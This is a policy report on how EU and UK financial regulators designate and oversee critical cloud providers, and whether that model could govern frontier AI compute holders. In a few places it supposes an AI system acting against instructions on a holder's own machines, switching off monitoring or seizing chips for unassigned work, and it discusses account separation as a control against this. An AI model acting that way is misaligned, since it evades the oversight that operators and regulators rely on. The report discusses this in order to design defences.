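# EU and UK oversight of critical cloud providers in finance as a model for AI compute

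## Why regulators began to oversee cloud providers, and the question for AI compute

Banks, insurers, exchanges and fund managers run a growing part of their business on other companies' computers. A few technology companies supply much of that capacity, so a fault at one of them can disrupt many financial firms at once. In response, financial regulators in the European Union and the United Kingdom now oversee some of these suppliers directly, as well as the financial firms they already supervised. The EU does this under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), and the UK does it under rules for critical third parties, for which Parliament amended the country's main financial services statute. A designated provider is a company that the authorities have named as critical under either regime.

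AI has a similar dependence. Developers train and run the most capable AI models on large clusters of specialised chips, and a handful of companies own most of the world's supply. Four of those companies also run the cloud businesses that UK regulators now oversee to protect the financial system. This overlap makes the financial regimes an obvious template to consider for AI compute, but how well they would fit depends on the problem legislators wrote them to solve.

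### What a bank buys, and what it cannot see

A cloud provider fills data centres with computers and rents out their use over a network. A bank that moves work to the provider no longer needs its own servers for that work. It pays for processing time, storage and ready-made software such as databases, while the provider maintains the buildings, the machines and much of the software that the bank's own programs run on. The cloud appeals to banks for its cost and scale, since they can add capacity for a busy day and give it up afterwards.

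The preamble to DORA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), lists work that financial firms now do digitally, including payments, securities clearing and settlement, algorithmic trading, lending, credit rating and insurance claims. Not all of this runs on rented machines, but *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, a note by the law firm TLT, describes processing transactions and hosting customer data as typical services of the companies that the EU has designated. A bank whose provider fails may be unable to take payments or show customers their balances even though its own finances are sound.

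A bank can reduce the risk of relying on a cloud provider by examining the provider before signing, keeping copies of its data elsewhere and preparing for a move, but it has limited power over the provider. The European Union's legislators observed that financial firms often struggled to negotiate terms that fitted their regulatory duties and to enforce rights their contracts already gave them, such as the right to audit the provider. Cloud companies sell standardised services to all kinds of customers, and many contracts gave banks no adequate way to monitor the provider's subcontractors.

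Better contracts would not address the larger problem of concentration risk, which arises when many users depend on the same few providers. Suppose that forty banks run their payment systems with provider A, and each plans to move to provider B if A fails. Each plan may be sensible on its own, but if A fails, all forty banks will turn to B at once, and B may not have enough capacity. No bank could identify this problem from its own records, because it cannot see the other banks' contracts, or correct it, because it has no say in which providers they use.

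Problems also spread quickly between financial firms. A bank that cannot pay leaves other banks short of money they were expecting, and customers who cannot reach their accounts may start to doubt the bank. The European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system, warned in 2020 that a local cyber incident could spread from any of about 22,000 EU financial firms to the entire system. UK regulators gave much the same reason for their own regime in a joint announcement, the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), explaining that disruption at a widely used provider could hit several firms or markets at once.

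### Why rules for banks left a gap

Before DORA, EU outsourcing rules placed duties on the financial firms that bought services, not on the providers. These rules included the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing and the European Securities and Markets Authority's (ESMA) 2021 guidelines on cloud outsourcing. A supervisor could ask a bank whether it had assessed its provider properly, and could act against the bank if it had not. The provider was not a regulated firm, and its only obligations to the financial supervisor were generally those in its contract with the bank.

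Supervisors who worked bank by bank also could not see the whole sector's dependence on technology companies. EU legislators concluded in DORA that national law did not give supervisors the mandates and tools to map this dependence or monitor its concentration. Capital rules, which were central to the reforms after the 2008 financial crisis, offered little help. Older EU laws often dealt with technology risk by requiring firms to hold capital against it, which helps a firm absorb losses but does not restart a payment system after an outage.

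Both regimes fill the gap by adding a layer of supervision above the contracts between financial firms and their providers. *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the UK regime as a move beyond supervising how financial firms manage their outsourcing, towards direct oversight of certain providers. The FCA stresses that financial firms are still responsible for due diligence, risk management and contingency planning. DORA strengthens both layers by setting out contractual rights for financial firms and creating a framework for continuous monitoring of the most important providers.

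DORA covers providers of information and communications technology, defined so broadly that it excludes little except traditional analogue telephone services. The UK regime can in principle cover any supplier, technological or not, whose failure would threaten financial stability or confidence. According to DORA's preamble, legislators brought cloud companies into a financial framework "in the absence of" an EU-wide authority for digital oversight across sectors. This is relevant to AI because the choice of financial regulators seems to have depended partly on which authorities already existed.

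The EU adopted DORA on 14 December 2022 and has applied it since 17 January 2025. The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, jointly designate critical providers. They published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025, according to *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) by ESMA, the securities authority. In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave new powers to the Bank of England, its supervisory arm the Prudential Regulation Authority, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Their rules came into force on 1 January 2025 but applied to no company until the Treasury's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026. The UK regulators and the ESAs signed a memorandum of understanding, dated 14 January 2026, to coordinate and share information,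 including during power outages and cyber-attacks, according to the Bank of England's *UK and EU regulators sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2026).

### Who holds frontier compute

Compute means computing capacity, and frontier compute means the large clusters of AI chips that developers use to train and run the most capable AI models. A compute holder is a company that controls a large share of frontier compute, whether it rents the capacity out or uses it itself.

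Some of the most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that works from company accounts, chip sales, analysts' reports and satellite images. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of calculation by that of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI processor, and multiplying by the number of chips. This makes different chips comparable on paper, though their performance on real work may differ.

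Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

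These estimates cover AI chips used for any purpose, including the many that select advertisements and social media posts, so they are only a rough guide to frontier compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a more tentative analysis, estimates that the five best-equipped frontier developers had access to less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. That share may rise quickly. The analysis includes a calculation, offered as a naive illustration rather than a forecast, in which OpenAI and Anthropic begin with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. They would then use about 80% of it within five years.

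The owners use their chips in quite different ways. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates with descriptions from its *AI Chip Owners*. The joint share for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle is the 71% minus the shares of Google and Meta. The figure for SpaceX compares its two main sites with a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents.

| Owner | Share of world AI compute, end of 2025 | Main uses | Designated for finance |
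|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about 25% | About half goes to its cloud business, which includes business use of its own Gemini models; the rest goes to Google DeepMind and to products such as search | EU and UK |
| Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle | about 36% together | Rental to cloud customers; Amazon and Microsoft also have AI laboratories of their own | EU and UK |
| Meta | about 10% | Its own AI laboratory, and the ranking of posts and advertisements | No |
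| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | about 3% | Its own models and, since 2026, rental to other developers | No |

A company may use its own AI compute, rent it to others, or rent more from them. xAI built its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, mainly for its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) lists Google as another customer. Meta, which had no cloud division as of June 2026, owns compute and also rents capacity from Google, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave. Microsoft gets some of its compute from smaller cloud companies and rents it on to its own customers. A developer may therefore depend on a company with which it has no contract, much as a bank depends on its provider's subcontractors.

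By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of it rented. As customers, they are roughly in the position of the banks in the financial regimes. Google and Meta are both providers and customers. DORA's legislators considered a similar arrangement, in which banks buy technology from another company in their own group. They warned against assuming that such services are less risky, but accepted that the bank may have more control over them.

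Individual sites have become very large. As of November 2026 the largest by power capacity was the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts it at about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average demand of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2 followed at 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. The order is uncertain because about one estimate in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database of 86 sites covered only 44% of global AI compute.

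Losing one large site could cripple a leading AI developer, even if it would barely reduce global AI compute. At the end of 2025, the New Carlisle site held around 500,000 H100-equivalents. That was about 3% of the roughly 16 million then in operation worldwide, but about two-fifths of Anthropic's estimated total.

The four companies whose subsidiaries the UK Treasury has designated as critical own about 60% of the world's AI compute, and PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* lists the same four among the EU's designated providers. Financial regulators do not oversee frontier compute, however. In the UK, their remit covers only the resilience of the services that the designated subsidiaries, such as Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, supply to UK financial firms, so it excludes an Indiana cluster that trains models for Anthropic. A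 House of Commons committee urged the Treasury in January 2026 to designate the major AI providers as well as the cloud companies, as Morrison Foerster notes, but the first four designations include no specialist AI developer.

### What could fail at a compute holder

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops or compromises everything that depends on it. A large market share does not by itself create one. Google's quarter of the world's AI compute is spread across many buildings, and a fire in one of them would leave the others running. But if a single administrator account or software update system reached all of those buildings, it would be a single point of failure for the whole quarter. Separate companies can also fail together when they rely on the same software or power grid, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

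Four kinds of failure matter for frontier compute:

- An outage, in which the machines stop or customers lose access to them. A power cut, a cooling fault or a bad software update could be the cause.
- An intrusion from outside. Criminals or a foreign state's hackers gain access to the holder's systems, where they might steal a trained model, sabotage work in progress or run programs of their own.
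- Misuse by insiders or by the owner. An employee with legitimate access might copy a customer's model, or the company's leadership might turn its clusters to a purpose that it hides from customers and the authorities.
- An AI system acting against instructions on the holder's own machines. A model that staff use to write code or manage servers might, for instance, switch off monitoring or take chips for work that nobody assigned to it.

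Customers notice an outage within minutes. The other three problems can leave every machine running normally while someone or something without authority directs what the machines do. Financial regulators have long experience with outages and intrusions, and the UK-EU memorandum gives examples of both. Misuse by the owner is different because a company that misuses its own clusters has reason to hide it from the regulator, whereas a company loses money with every outage and so shares the regulator's wish to prevent the next one.

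The question for AI compute is whether oversight like that which the EU and the UK apply to designated providers could make these failures at compute holders rarer, smaller or shorter. A failure is smaller if it affects less of the compute, and shorter if the holder regains normal service or control sooner. The answer may depend on the regulatory tool. An inspector who finds a poorly guarded administrator account can help prevent a break-in, while a duty to report incidents takes effect only after something has gone wrong, so it can at most limit that incident's spread and speed the recovery.

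## How a provider is designated as critical

Financial regulators can inspect a cloud company under these regimes only after the authorities designate it as critical. In the EU, the ESAs make that decision largely by applying numerical thresholds to data that financial firms file about their technology contracts. In the UK, the Treasury judges the danger to the financial system. Both methods measure a provider's importance through its customers, which is a poor fit for AI compute because some of the largest compute holders sell little or none of their capacity.

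### Registers and thresholds in the EU

The EU's DORA requires each financial firm to keep a register of its contracts for technology services. It covers even services that do not directly support a critical function, according to Libnanews' *Banks*, a November 2026 report on the European Central Bank's plans to review cloud dependence. Under DORA, national supervisors send the data each year, in aggregated form, to the Oversight Forum, a committee of EU and national supervisors. If forty banks rely on the same provider, the supervisors can now see all forty contracts together.

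Article 31(2) of DORA sets four criteria for deciding which providers are critical: how badly a large failure would disrupt financial services, how important the provider's customers are to the financial system, whether they use the provider for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. A critical or important function is, roughly, one whose disruption would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law.

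*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../.... of 22.2.2024* (European Commission, 2024), since numbered 2024/1502, turns these criteria into a two-step test. In the first step, a provider must meet every numerical threshold in the table. Only services that support critical or important functions count towards the thresholds.

| What the ESAs measure | Threshold in step 1 |
|---|---|
| Share of financial firms that use the provider | At least 10% of the firms in one category, such as insurers, which together hold at least 10% of that category's assets |
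| Use by systemically important banks | One bank of global importance, or three of importance within the EU or a member state, or one of the latter with an official importance score above 3,000 |
| Use by other systemically important firms | One central securities depository, clearing house, trading venue or trade repository, or three firms of other kinds |
| Difficulty of replacement | For at least 10% of the firms in one category, no other provider has the capacity, or a move would be highly difficult |

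Suppose the EU has 2,000 insurers and a provider runs the claims systems of 240 of them, or 12%. The provider meets the first threshold if those insurers also hold at least 10% of the sector's assets, but not if they are all small and hold only 6%. The replacement threshold is harder to meet because it is also a share of all 2,000 insurers. At least 200 of the provider's 240 customers would need to have no alternative or find it highly difficult to move.

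Providers that pass the first step go on to a second, which has no numerical cut-offs. The ESAs consider how severely losing the service would affect customers, whether the important customers also depend on one another, and whether real alternatives exist. They also consider whether the provider relies on the same subcontractors for critical services. The Commission wanted the ESAs to assess subcontractors too and designate those that qualify. This allows the ESAs to oversee a company that no bank has hired directly.

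The Commission kept the 10% thresholds despite objections during consultation. Several companies and associations said 10% was too low and would produce a long list of providers. Some suggested starting with higher thresholds, to cover the largest providers first, and lowering them later. Others doubted that the ESAs could collect comparable data on market share, since a provider might dominate one narrow service and barely compete in the rest.

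### Notice, objections and exemptions

A provider that the ESAs assess as critical has six weeks to object in writing. If the ESAs then designate it, oversight must start within a month of the final notice, and the provider has to tell its financial customers. One of the three ESAs serves as Lead Overseer, the authority in charge of that provider. The role goes to the ESA whose sector accounts for the largest share of assets among the provider's customers. If a provider's bank customers hold €10 trillion in assets and its insurance customers hold €4 trillion, the European Banking Authority is the Lead Overseer.

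DORA exempts four groups from designation:

- financial firms that supply technology to other financial firms;
- companies that supply technology only within their own corporate group;
- providers already under oversight that supports the work of the EU's central banks, such as keeping payment systems running;
- providers that operate in a single member state and serve only financial firms active in that state.

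The exemption for services supplied within a corporate group matters most for AI compute, because Google and Meta both run AI labs on their own machines.

A provider that is not on the list can also apply to join it, and the ESAs must decide within six months. The ESAs' director of DORA oversight has said that AI companies have shown interest in the regime (UA.News, *EU may extend financial oversight to AI companies*, December 2026).

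The ESAs designated the first 19 companies in November 2025. ESMA describes their services as ranging from core infrastructure to business and data services. The list includes the four large cloud companies, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, although some press reports leave Oracle out. It also includes companies that run other firms' technology for them and companies that make technology specifically for finance, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU regulators announce list of critical ICT third party providers* (2025). None of the 19 specialises in AI. DORA requires the ESAs to update the list every year, but reports in early December 2026 still referred to the original 19.

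The law firm also said that some providers missing from the list could arguably meet the criteria. It cited recent outages, including one on the day the ESAs published the list, as evidence that financial services depend on a wider network of suppliers. Supervisors may be able to reach some of those suppliers by examining how designated providers choose their subcontractors.

### The Treasury's judgement in the UK

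Under section 312L of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the UK Treasury may designate a company that serves at least one financial firm if it believes that a failure or disruption of the company's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how much the services matter to essential activities and the number and type of financial firms that use them, but UK law sets no percentage thresholds. Essential activities include those essential to the UK economy as well as to the financial system.

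HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) sets out the usual sequence. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA recommend a company for designation. If the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the company, which usually has three months to respond. The Treasury consults the regulators and aims to decide within another three months. It then designates the company through regulations that need no debate or vote in Parliament. The Treasury can also act without a recommendation, and it can remove a designation when a company no longer poses a systemic risk.

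The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* named four legal entities. One is Oracle Corporation UK Limited, and the other three are regional subsidiaries: Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL. A second group followed in November, bringing the total to nine, according to Wraight (2026) in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

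The five additions are BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. According to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*, they add services such as investment management technology and payments. Form3, a payments technology company, says it runs its systems on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one cloud fails. Its designation shows that banks can rely on a critical provider that itself relies on cloud companies.

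### Why the UK began with four and the EU with 19

Timing explains some of the difference. The Treasury began with the largest cloud providers to UK finance and describes the regime as rolling, whereas the ESAs assessed the whole market and published one list. The UK more than doubled its number of designated providers within about four months.

The ESAs must designate any provider that passes both steps, while the Treasury has discretion. A provider can meet the percentage thresholds through just one of DORA's 20 categories of financial firm, so a company that matters mainly to insurers could qualify if it also met the requirements on systemically important customers. The Treasury has to judge the danger to the UK financial system as a whole. In a letter to MPs quoted by the law firm HSF Kramer, it said it intended to designate "only a small number" of providers.

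The authorities also had different data. The ESAs could draw on registers from financial firms across the EU, while the UK's new reporting rules for third-party contracts do not start until 18 March 2027. HSF Kramer expects the new reports to help the UK regulators identify further candidates, so the UK list may grow.

### What it means to designate a subsidiary

The Treasury designates one company within a large technology group rather than the whole group. It told MPs that its assessments included "identifying the most relevant entity for designation". Three of the first four companies designated are regional subsidiaries. The Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)* confirms that designated companies may be outside the UK.

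This gives the regulators a company that is accountable for the services UK firms buy, but that company may not control everything those services depend on. Suppose engineers at an American parent run the login system for a cloud's customers worldwide. A fault in that system would lock out UK banks, and the European subsidiary might have to wait for the parent to fix it. The subsidiary must still manage the risk, but the parent is not the designated provider, which limits what inspectors can do abroad.

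The EU takes more account of corporate groups than the UK does. If a provider belongs to a group, the ESAs assess the group's services together. A designated provider from outside the EU must have an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or financial firms may no longer use it. This rule gives the provider a commercial reason to set up a local company that the ESAs can deal with.

For compute, a regional sales subsidiary could be the wrong company to designate. The subsidiary that signs contracts in Dublin or London may not own any part of a training cluster in Indiana or have access to the software that controls it. A compute regulator would need to find out which companies in the group own the chips, run the sites and hold the most powerful administrator accounts, and then designate either the group or all of those companies.

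### Which criteria carry over to compute

Frontier developers would take the place of banks in a compute version of the EU test. The regulator would ask how many developers use a holder's machines, for what, and how quickly those developers could move elsewhere.

What the computing power is used for makes a large difference. A developer can usually restart an interrupted training run from a saved copy and lose some days of work, but an outage on the machines that run a finished model cuts customers off at once. The machines that store a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, may be a small part of the total but would be a thief's main target. How easily a developer can replace a provider depends on whether another provider has enough free chips and whether the developer's software works on them. A developer that has written its software for Google's chips, for example,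 would need to adapt it before moving to Nvidia's.

The EU's percentages would not work unchanged for AI compute. Thousands of banks operate in the EU, so 10% of them is a substantial group. If a regulator counted only the five best-equipped frontier developers, one customer would make up 20% of the category, and any company that rented a single rack of chips to one of them would meet the 10% threshold. The asset threshold has a similar flaw, because the formula counts all of each customer's assets, however little the customer buys. If the same formula were applied to compute, a small cloud company that supplied 1% of OpenAI's chips would be counted as supplying all of them. A better measure would be the share of a developer's compute that the provider supplies.

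That share is hard to calculate because no register of compute contracts exists. Epoch AI's estimates of who owns and who uses AI chips cannot show what work runs under which contract or when the contract ends. A useful register would record, for each large contract:

- the number and type of chips, and their location;
- the work the developer does on them, and how long it would need to move that work;
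- any other company that supplies the chips, the building or the management software;
- who has administrator access, including any AI systems that have it.

The last item has no equivalent in the EU's numerical thresholds, but it would help a regulator find the shared accounts through which an intruder or a misbehaving AI system could reach many sites. The register would need strong protection, since a foreign intelligence service could use it to find the most valuable models.

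A register could reveal weaknesses that developers cannot see on their own, though it would not prevent failures. If three developers planned to use the same spare capacity in an emergency, the regulator could tell them before they needed it. The data would also have to be more current than in finance, where the ESAs' assessment can rest on information from the end of the previous year. If the world's AI compute tripled in a year, as in Epoch AI's illustrative calculation, a year-old register would record about a third of the current stock. A duty to report every large new contract within weeks would suit this market better than an annual return.

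### A simple test on three compute holders

Suppose a regulator designates any compute holder that supplies at least 10% of the compute a frontier developer uses, if the developer could not replace that supply within three months. The 10% comes from the EU thresholds, and the three months is an assumption for this example.

Amazon would very probably qualify as critical. Its New Carlisle site alone accounted for roughly 42% of Anthropic's estimated compute at the end of 2025. Even if the site's compute were actually lower by a factor of 1.4 and Anthropic's total were twice the estimate, the share would still be about 15%. Anthropic's deal to rent Colossus 1 shows that a developer can find large blocks of capacity elsewhere, but counting on one being free within three months would be optimistic.

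A specialist AI cloud such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and offers fewer other services than the big cloud companies, is harder to classify. If such a company supplied 150,000 H100-equivalents directly to OpenAI, which had about 1.7 million, its share would be just under 9%, below the threshold. If it also rented 50,000 to Microsoft, which passed them on to OpenAI, its true share would be nearly 12%. OpenAI's records might list those 50,000 under Microsoft, so the regulator would need the subcontracting data to calculate the share correctly. OpenAI might also find this capacity easier to replace, because the amount is smaller and specialist clouds mostly use Nvidia chips, which many other companies also rent out.

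Meta is an example of a developer that owns its clusters. It would fail the first condition because it had no cloud business and supplied no compute to other developers. Yet it owned about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI was using. Meta would easily meet the condition if the regulator counted its own laboratory as a customer, but the regulator would then have to drop DORA's exemption for supply within a group.

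| Compute holder | At least 10% of a developer's compute | Hard to replace in three months | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, about 42% of Anthropic's from one site | Probably | Designate |
| Specialist AI cloud (invented figures) | 9% or 12%, depending on subcontracts | Uncertain | Depends on contract data |
| Meta | No outside developers | Does not apply | Not designated |

### Whom a customer-based test leaves out

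Leaving Meta out is reasonable when the risk is an outage, because if its clusters stop, its own products and research suffer but no other developer loses capacity. That reasoning doesn't apply to the other risks, which don't depend on whether the owner has customers. A thief who steals a model from Meta's machines, or an insider who secretly uses them, could do as much harm as one at a cloud company of the same size. An AI system that took over part of a cluster would also gain the same computing power at either company.

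A customer-based test could also produce a different result for the same machines. Colossus 1 would not have counted while xAI used it only for its own models, but its owner would probably have qualified once Anthropic rented the whole site.

A compute regime could avoid this by adding a second route to designation, based on how much compute a company controls. A threshold of 10% of the world's AI compute would include Google and at least one of Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, since those three together hold about 36%. Meta would be almost exactly at the threshold. SpaceX, with about 3%, would fall well below it despite owning one of the world's largest AI sites. A fixed threshold of 200,000 H100-equivalents would include SpaceX, which had around 600,000, but the regulator would have to raise it as chips improve to avoid designating ever smaller companies.

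## What overseers can inspect, demand and enforce

A designated provider in the EU must open its records and buildings to the overseers, but it does not have to make the changes they recommend. If it declines, the authorities' strongest remaining measure is to make its customers stop using it. The UK regulators can issue binding orders but have few good ways to punish a provider that disobeys. The difference between finding a weakness and getting it repaired matters for AI compute, because an administrator account that can reach every site stays dangerous until the holder changes it.

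### One oversight cycle in the EU

Under Articles 33 to 42 of the EU's DORA, the overseers assess each year the risks that a provider's services pose to financial firms and draft an oversight plan. The provider has 15 days to comment on the draft, mainly on how the planned work might affect its customers outside finance. Once the plan is in place, national supervisors need the Lead Overseer's agreement before they take their own measures concerning the provider.

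Each provider has its own joint examination team, which carries out most of the oversight. Its members come from the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) and from the national authorities that supervise the provider's financial customers. The provider's cybersecurity regulator and one authority from its home member state may also send staff. The three ESAs have run these teams through a single joint directorate since October 2024, according to their *Guide on oversight activities* (2025). The law firm PwC Legal (2026) reports that the European Banking Authority (EBA) is the Lead Overseer for all 19 providers.

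Between larger examinations, the team meets the provider's staff and reads regular reports, such as security test results and technology budgets. If something unexpected happens, it can ask for more information by "simple request" or by formal decision. The provider may decline to answer a simple request, but any answer it gives must be accurate. It must answer a request made by formal decision or pay a daily penalty.

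In a general investigation, the team can examine and copy records, call in the company's representatives to explain them, and request records of telephone and data traffic. The team may study one company or compare the same risk at several. In an on-site inspection, it can also enter business premises and seal rooms or records while it works. It normally gives reasonable notice, but it can arrive unannounced in an emergency or when notice would make the inspection ineffective.

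The team then writes a report. The provider checks it for errors, and both sides discuss the main findings. The Lead Overseer has three months from the end of the inspection to adopt recommendations. The provider has 60 days to accept them or explain its refusal. If it accepts, it submits a repair plan. The European Supervisory Authorities expect simple repairs to take three to six months and complex ones up to two years.

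If an inspection ended on 31 March 2027, the recommendations would be due by 30 June and the provider's answer by 29 August. Complex fixes could take until summer 2029. This timetable is slow for a market growing as fast as AI compute.

The three-month limit starts only when the examination ends, and the examination can be long. Alliancy's *Un an après l'application effective de DORA* reports that the telecoms group Orange, one of the 19 providers, has been under audit for a year and does not expect the result before February 2027. A legal director at its business division said the examiners had needed time to understand the company. Orange has already reduced about thirty points of concern to nine by improving its governance, processes and record-keeping. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that an examination can lead a provider to fix problems before it receives a formal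 recommendation.

### Recommendations on single points of failure

To address concentration, Article 35(1)(d)(ii) of DORA allows the Lead Overseer to make recommendations on the terms under which a provider supplies its services, and on their technical implementation, with the aim of "preventing the generation of single points of failure". The Lead Overseer can also make recommendations on security measures, including encryption and software updates, and on the provider's use of subcontractors. It can advise a provider against hiring a subcontractor outside the EU if the work supports a critical function and the arrangement poses a clear and serious risk.

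Suppose inspectors find that a provider sends each update of its login software to every region at once. A faulty update would lock out all its customers. The Lead Overseer could recommend that the provider update one region first and wait a day before continuing, so that a fault would affect only that region's customers.

A compute overseer could similarly recommend that a holder create separate administrator accounts for each site, or require a second person's approval for any command that affects several sites. One stolen or misused account would then give a hacker or dishonest employee access to one site instead of all of them. The same separation would limit an AI system acting against instructions, but it would do much less to restrain the company's leaders, who could order staff to remove it.

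The overseers keep their recommendations confidential but send them to the provider and to national supervisors, who tell financial firms about the risks. Libnanews reports that the European Central Bank will pass these warnings on to the banks concerned.

### What the daily penalty punishes

The Lead Overseer can impose a daily penalty on a provider until it complies. The penalty applies when a provider withholds information the overseer has demanded by decision, obstructs an investigation or inspection, or fails to report what it has done about recommendations. Refusing a recommendation carries no penalty, because recommendations are not binding. Unlike DORA, the EU's AI Act allows fines for breaches of its obligations.

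The provider first gets at least 30 days to comply and a chance to answer the findings against it. The penalty can then reach 1% of the provider's average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for at most six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the ceiling works out as follows:

- Average daily turnover is €100 billion divided by 365, or about €274 million.
- The maximum daily penalty is 1% of that, or about €2.74 million.
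- Over six months, or about 182 days, the total is about €499 million.

The total penalty is capped at about 0.5% of a year's turnover, because the provider pays at most 1% of its turnover for half a year. If the company in the example keeps a quarter of its turnover as profit, the maximum penalty would equal about 2% of its annual profit. This may be enough to make a company hand over inconvenient documents, but a company hiding serious misuse of its own clusters might prefer to pay. However, the Lead Overseer normally has to publish the penalty, which would draw attention to the refusal.

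The penalty also depends on which company the European Supervisory Authorities designate, because DORA bases it on that company's turnover. They designate the parent company where they can. If they designated only a sales subsidiary with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum penalty would fall to about €50 million.

Overseers put direct pressure on a provider that refuses a recommendation mainly through publicity. They must normally name the provider publicly and describe the type of non-compliance if it does not answer within 60 days or if they find its explanation inadequate. This duty does not expressly cover a provider that accepts a recommendation and then does nothing. In that case, the overseers would see the lack of progress in the provider's reports, but they would have to rely on its customers for stronger pressure.

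### Making customers leave

National authorities can exert that pressure under Article 42. A bank must take account of the risks that a recommendation identifies in its provider. If its supervisor thinks it hasn't, the supervisor warns it that an order may follow within 60 days. As a last resort, the supervisor can make the bank suspend all or part of its use of the service until the provider deals with the risk. If necessary, it can make the bank end the contract. A provider that obstructs an inspection also risks losing customers in this way.

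The threat of ordering banks to leave a provider is only as credible as their ability to move elsewhere. Suppose forty banks run their payments with provider A, each would need 18 months to move, and provider B has room for only ten of them. If supervisors ordered all forty to leave A next month, they would cause the outage they wanted to prevent. DORA therefore requires supervisors to consider whether suspension would endanger a bank's operations, and to give the bank enough time to carry out its exit plan. Provider A could reasonably doubt that such an order would ever come.

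The threat of ordering banks to stop using a provider is weakest against the most critical providers, since the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) designate them partly because they are hard to replace. Supervisors could more credibly stop banks from moving new work to a provider while letting them keep their existing payment systems there. The provider would still lose future business.

Even a ban would need coordination, because each national authority decides for its own firms. The Lead Overseer can give the authorities its opinion to encourage a common approach, but the opinion is neither binding nor public, so a provider might be banned in one member state and still sell freely in another.

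Compute oversight would have the same weakness. If a regulator made Anthropic leave the New Carlisle site, Anthropic would lose a large part of its compute. Barring it from renting more capacity from Amazon until Amazon repaired the fault would harm Anthropic less, and Amazon could still lose a good deal of business in a fast-growing market. Neither kind of order would affect Meta, which had no outside compute customers to lose. A compute regime would need power over the holder itself, for instance to make it disconnect a site or withdraw an account.

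### Inspection outside the EU

The largest frontier sites are in the United States, where EU officials have no automatic right of entry. Article 36 of DORA allows the Lead Overseer to inspect a site outside the EU only if:

- the inspection is necessary for its oversight duties;
- the inspection relates directly to services for EU financial firms;
- the provider consents;
- the foreign authority has received official notice and does not object.

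The inspectors also have fewer powers there. They can enter premises, examine and copy records, and interview people who agree to talk, but they cannot summon company representatives, request telephone and data-traffic records, or seal rooms. If they cannot visit, they must work from the evidence they have and take the gap into account in their recommendations.

The European Supervisory Authorities can demand documents and other information about a foreign provider's operations outside the EU, including a list of its facilities there. They expect the provider's EU subsidiary to be able to obtain information from the rest of the group, and to have managers with enough authority to make commitments on the provider's behalf.

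*Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts among risk managers about how far EU regulators could impose their will on foreign technology companies, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. These doubts are well founded for inspections, which the provider can decline, but weaker for penalties, which DORA bases on worldwide turnover, and for restrictions on EU customers, which apply wherever the provider keeps its machines.

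For compute, the consent requirement would matter most when the owner is the one misusing it. A company using part of an Indiana cluster for a hidden purpose could refuse a visit from EU inspectors, and the refusal would probably not count as obstruction, because DORA makes such visits conditional on the company's consent. For an inspection to be effective, American authorities would have to conduct it or require the company to admit foreign inspectors.

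### Binding directions in the UK

UK regulators have more direct authority over a designated provider. The Financial Services and Markets Act allows them to make rules for designated providers and to direct a provider to take or refrain from a particular step. They can demand information, appoint investigators and require a report from a skilled person (an outside expert such as a cybersecurity firm).

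If a provider breaks a rule or ignores a direction, the regulators can censure it publicly and can stop it from supplying services to UK financial firms or attach conditions to the supply. The Act does not appear to let them fine a designated provider, although they can fine the banks they supervise. They also cannot revoke a provider's licence, because it does not need one. The FCA stresses that designation is different from authorisation, the permission a bank needs to operate.

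In the login software example, the EU overseer could only recommend that the provider update one region at a time, while the UK regulators could order it to do so for services to UK firms. But if the provider disobeyed, banning it from supplying those firms would harm them in the same way as an EU suspension order. The regulators could more easily use a condition that lets existing services continue but bars the provider from taking on new financial customers until it complies.

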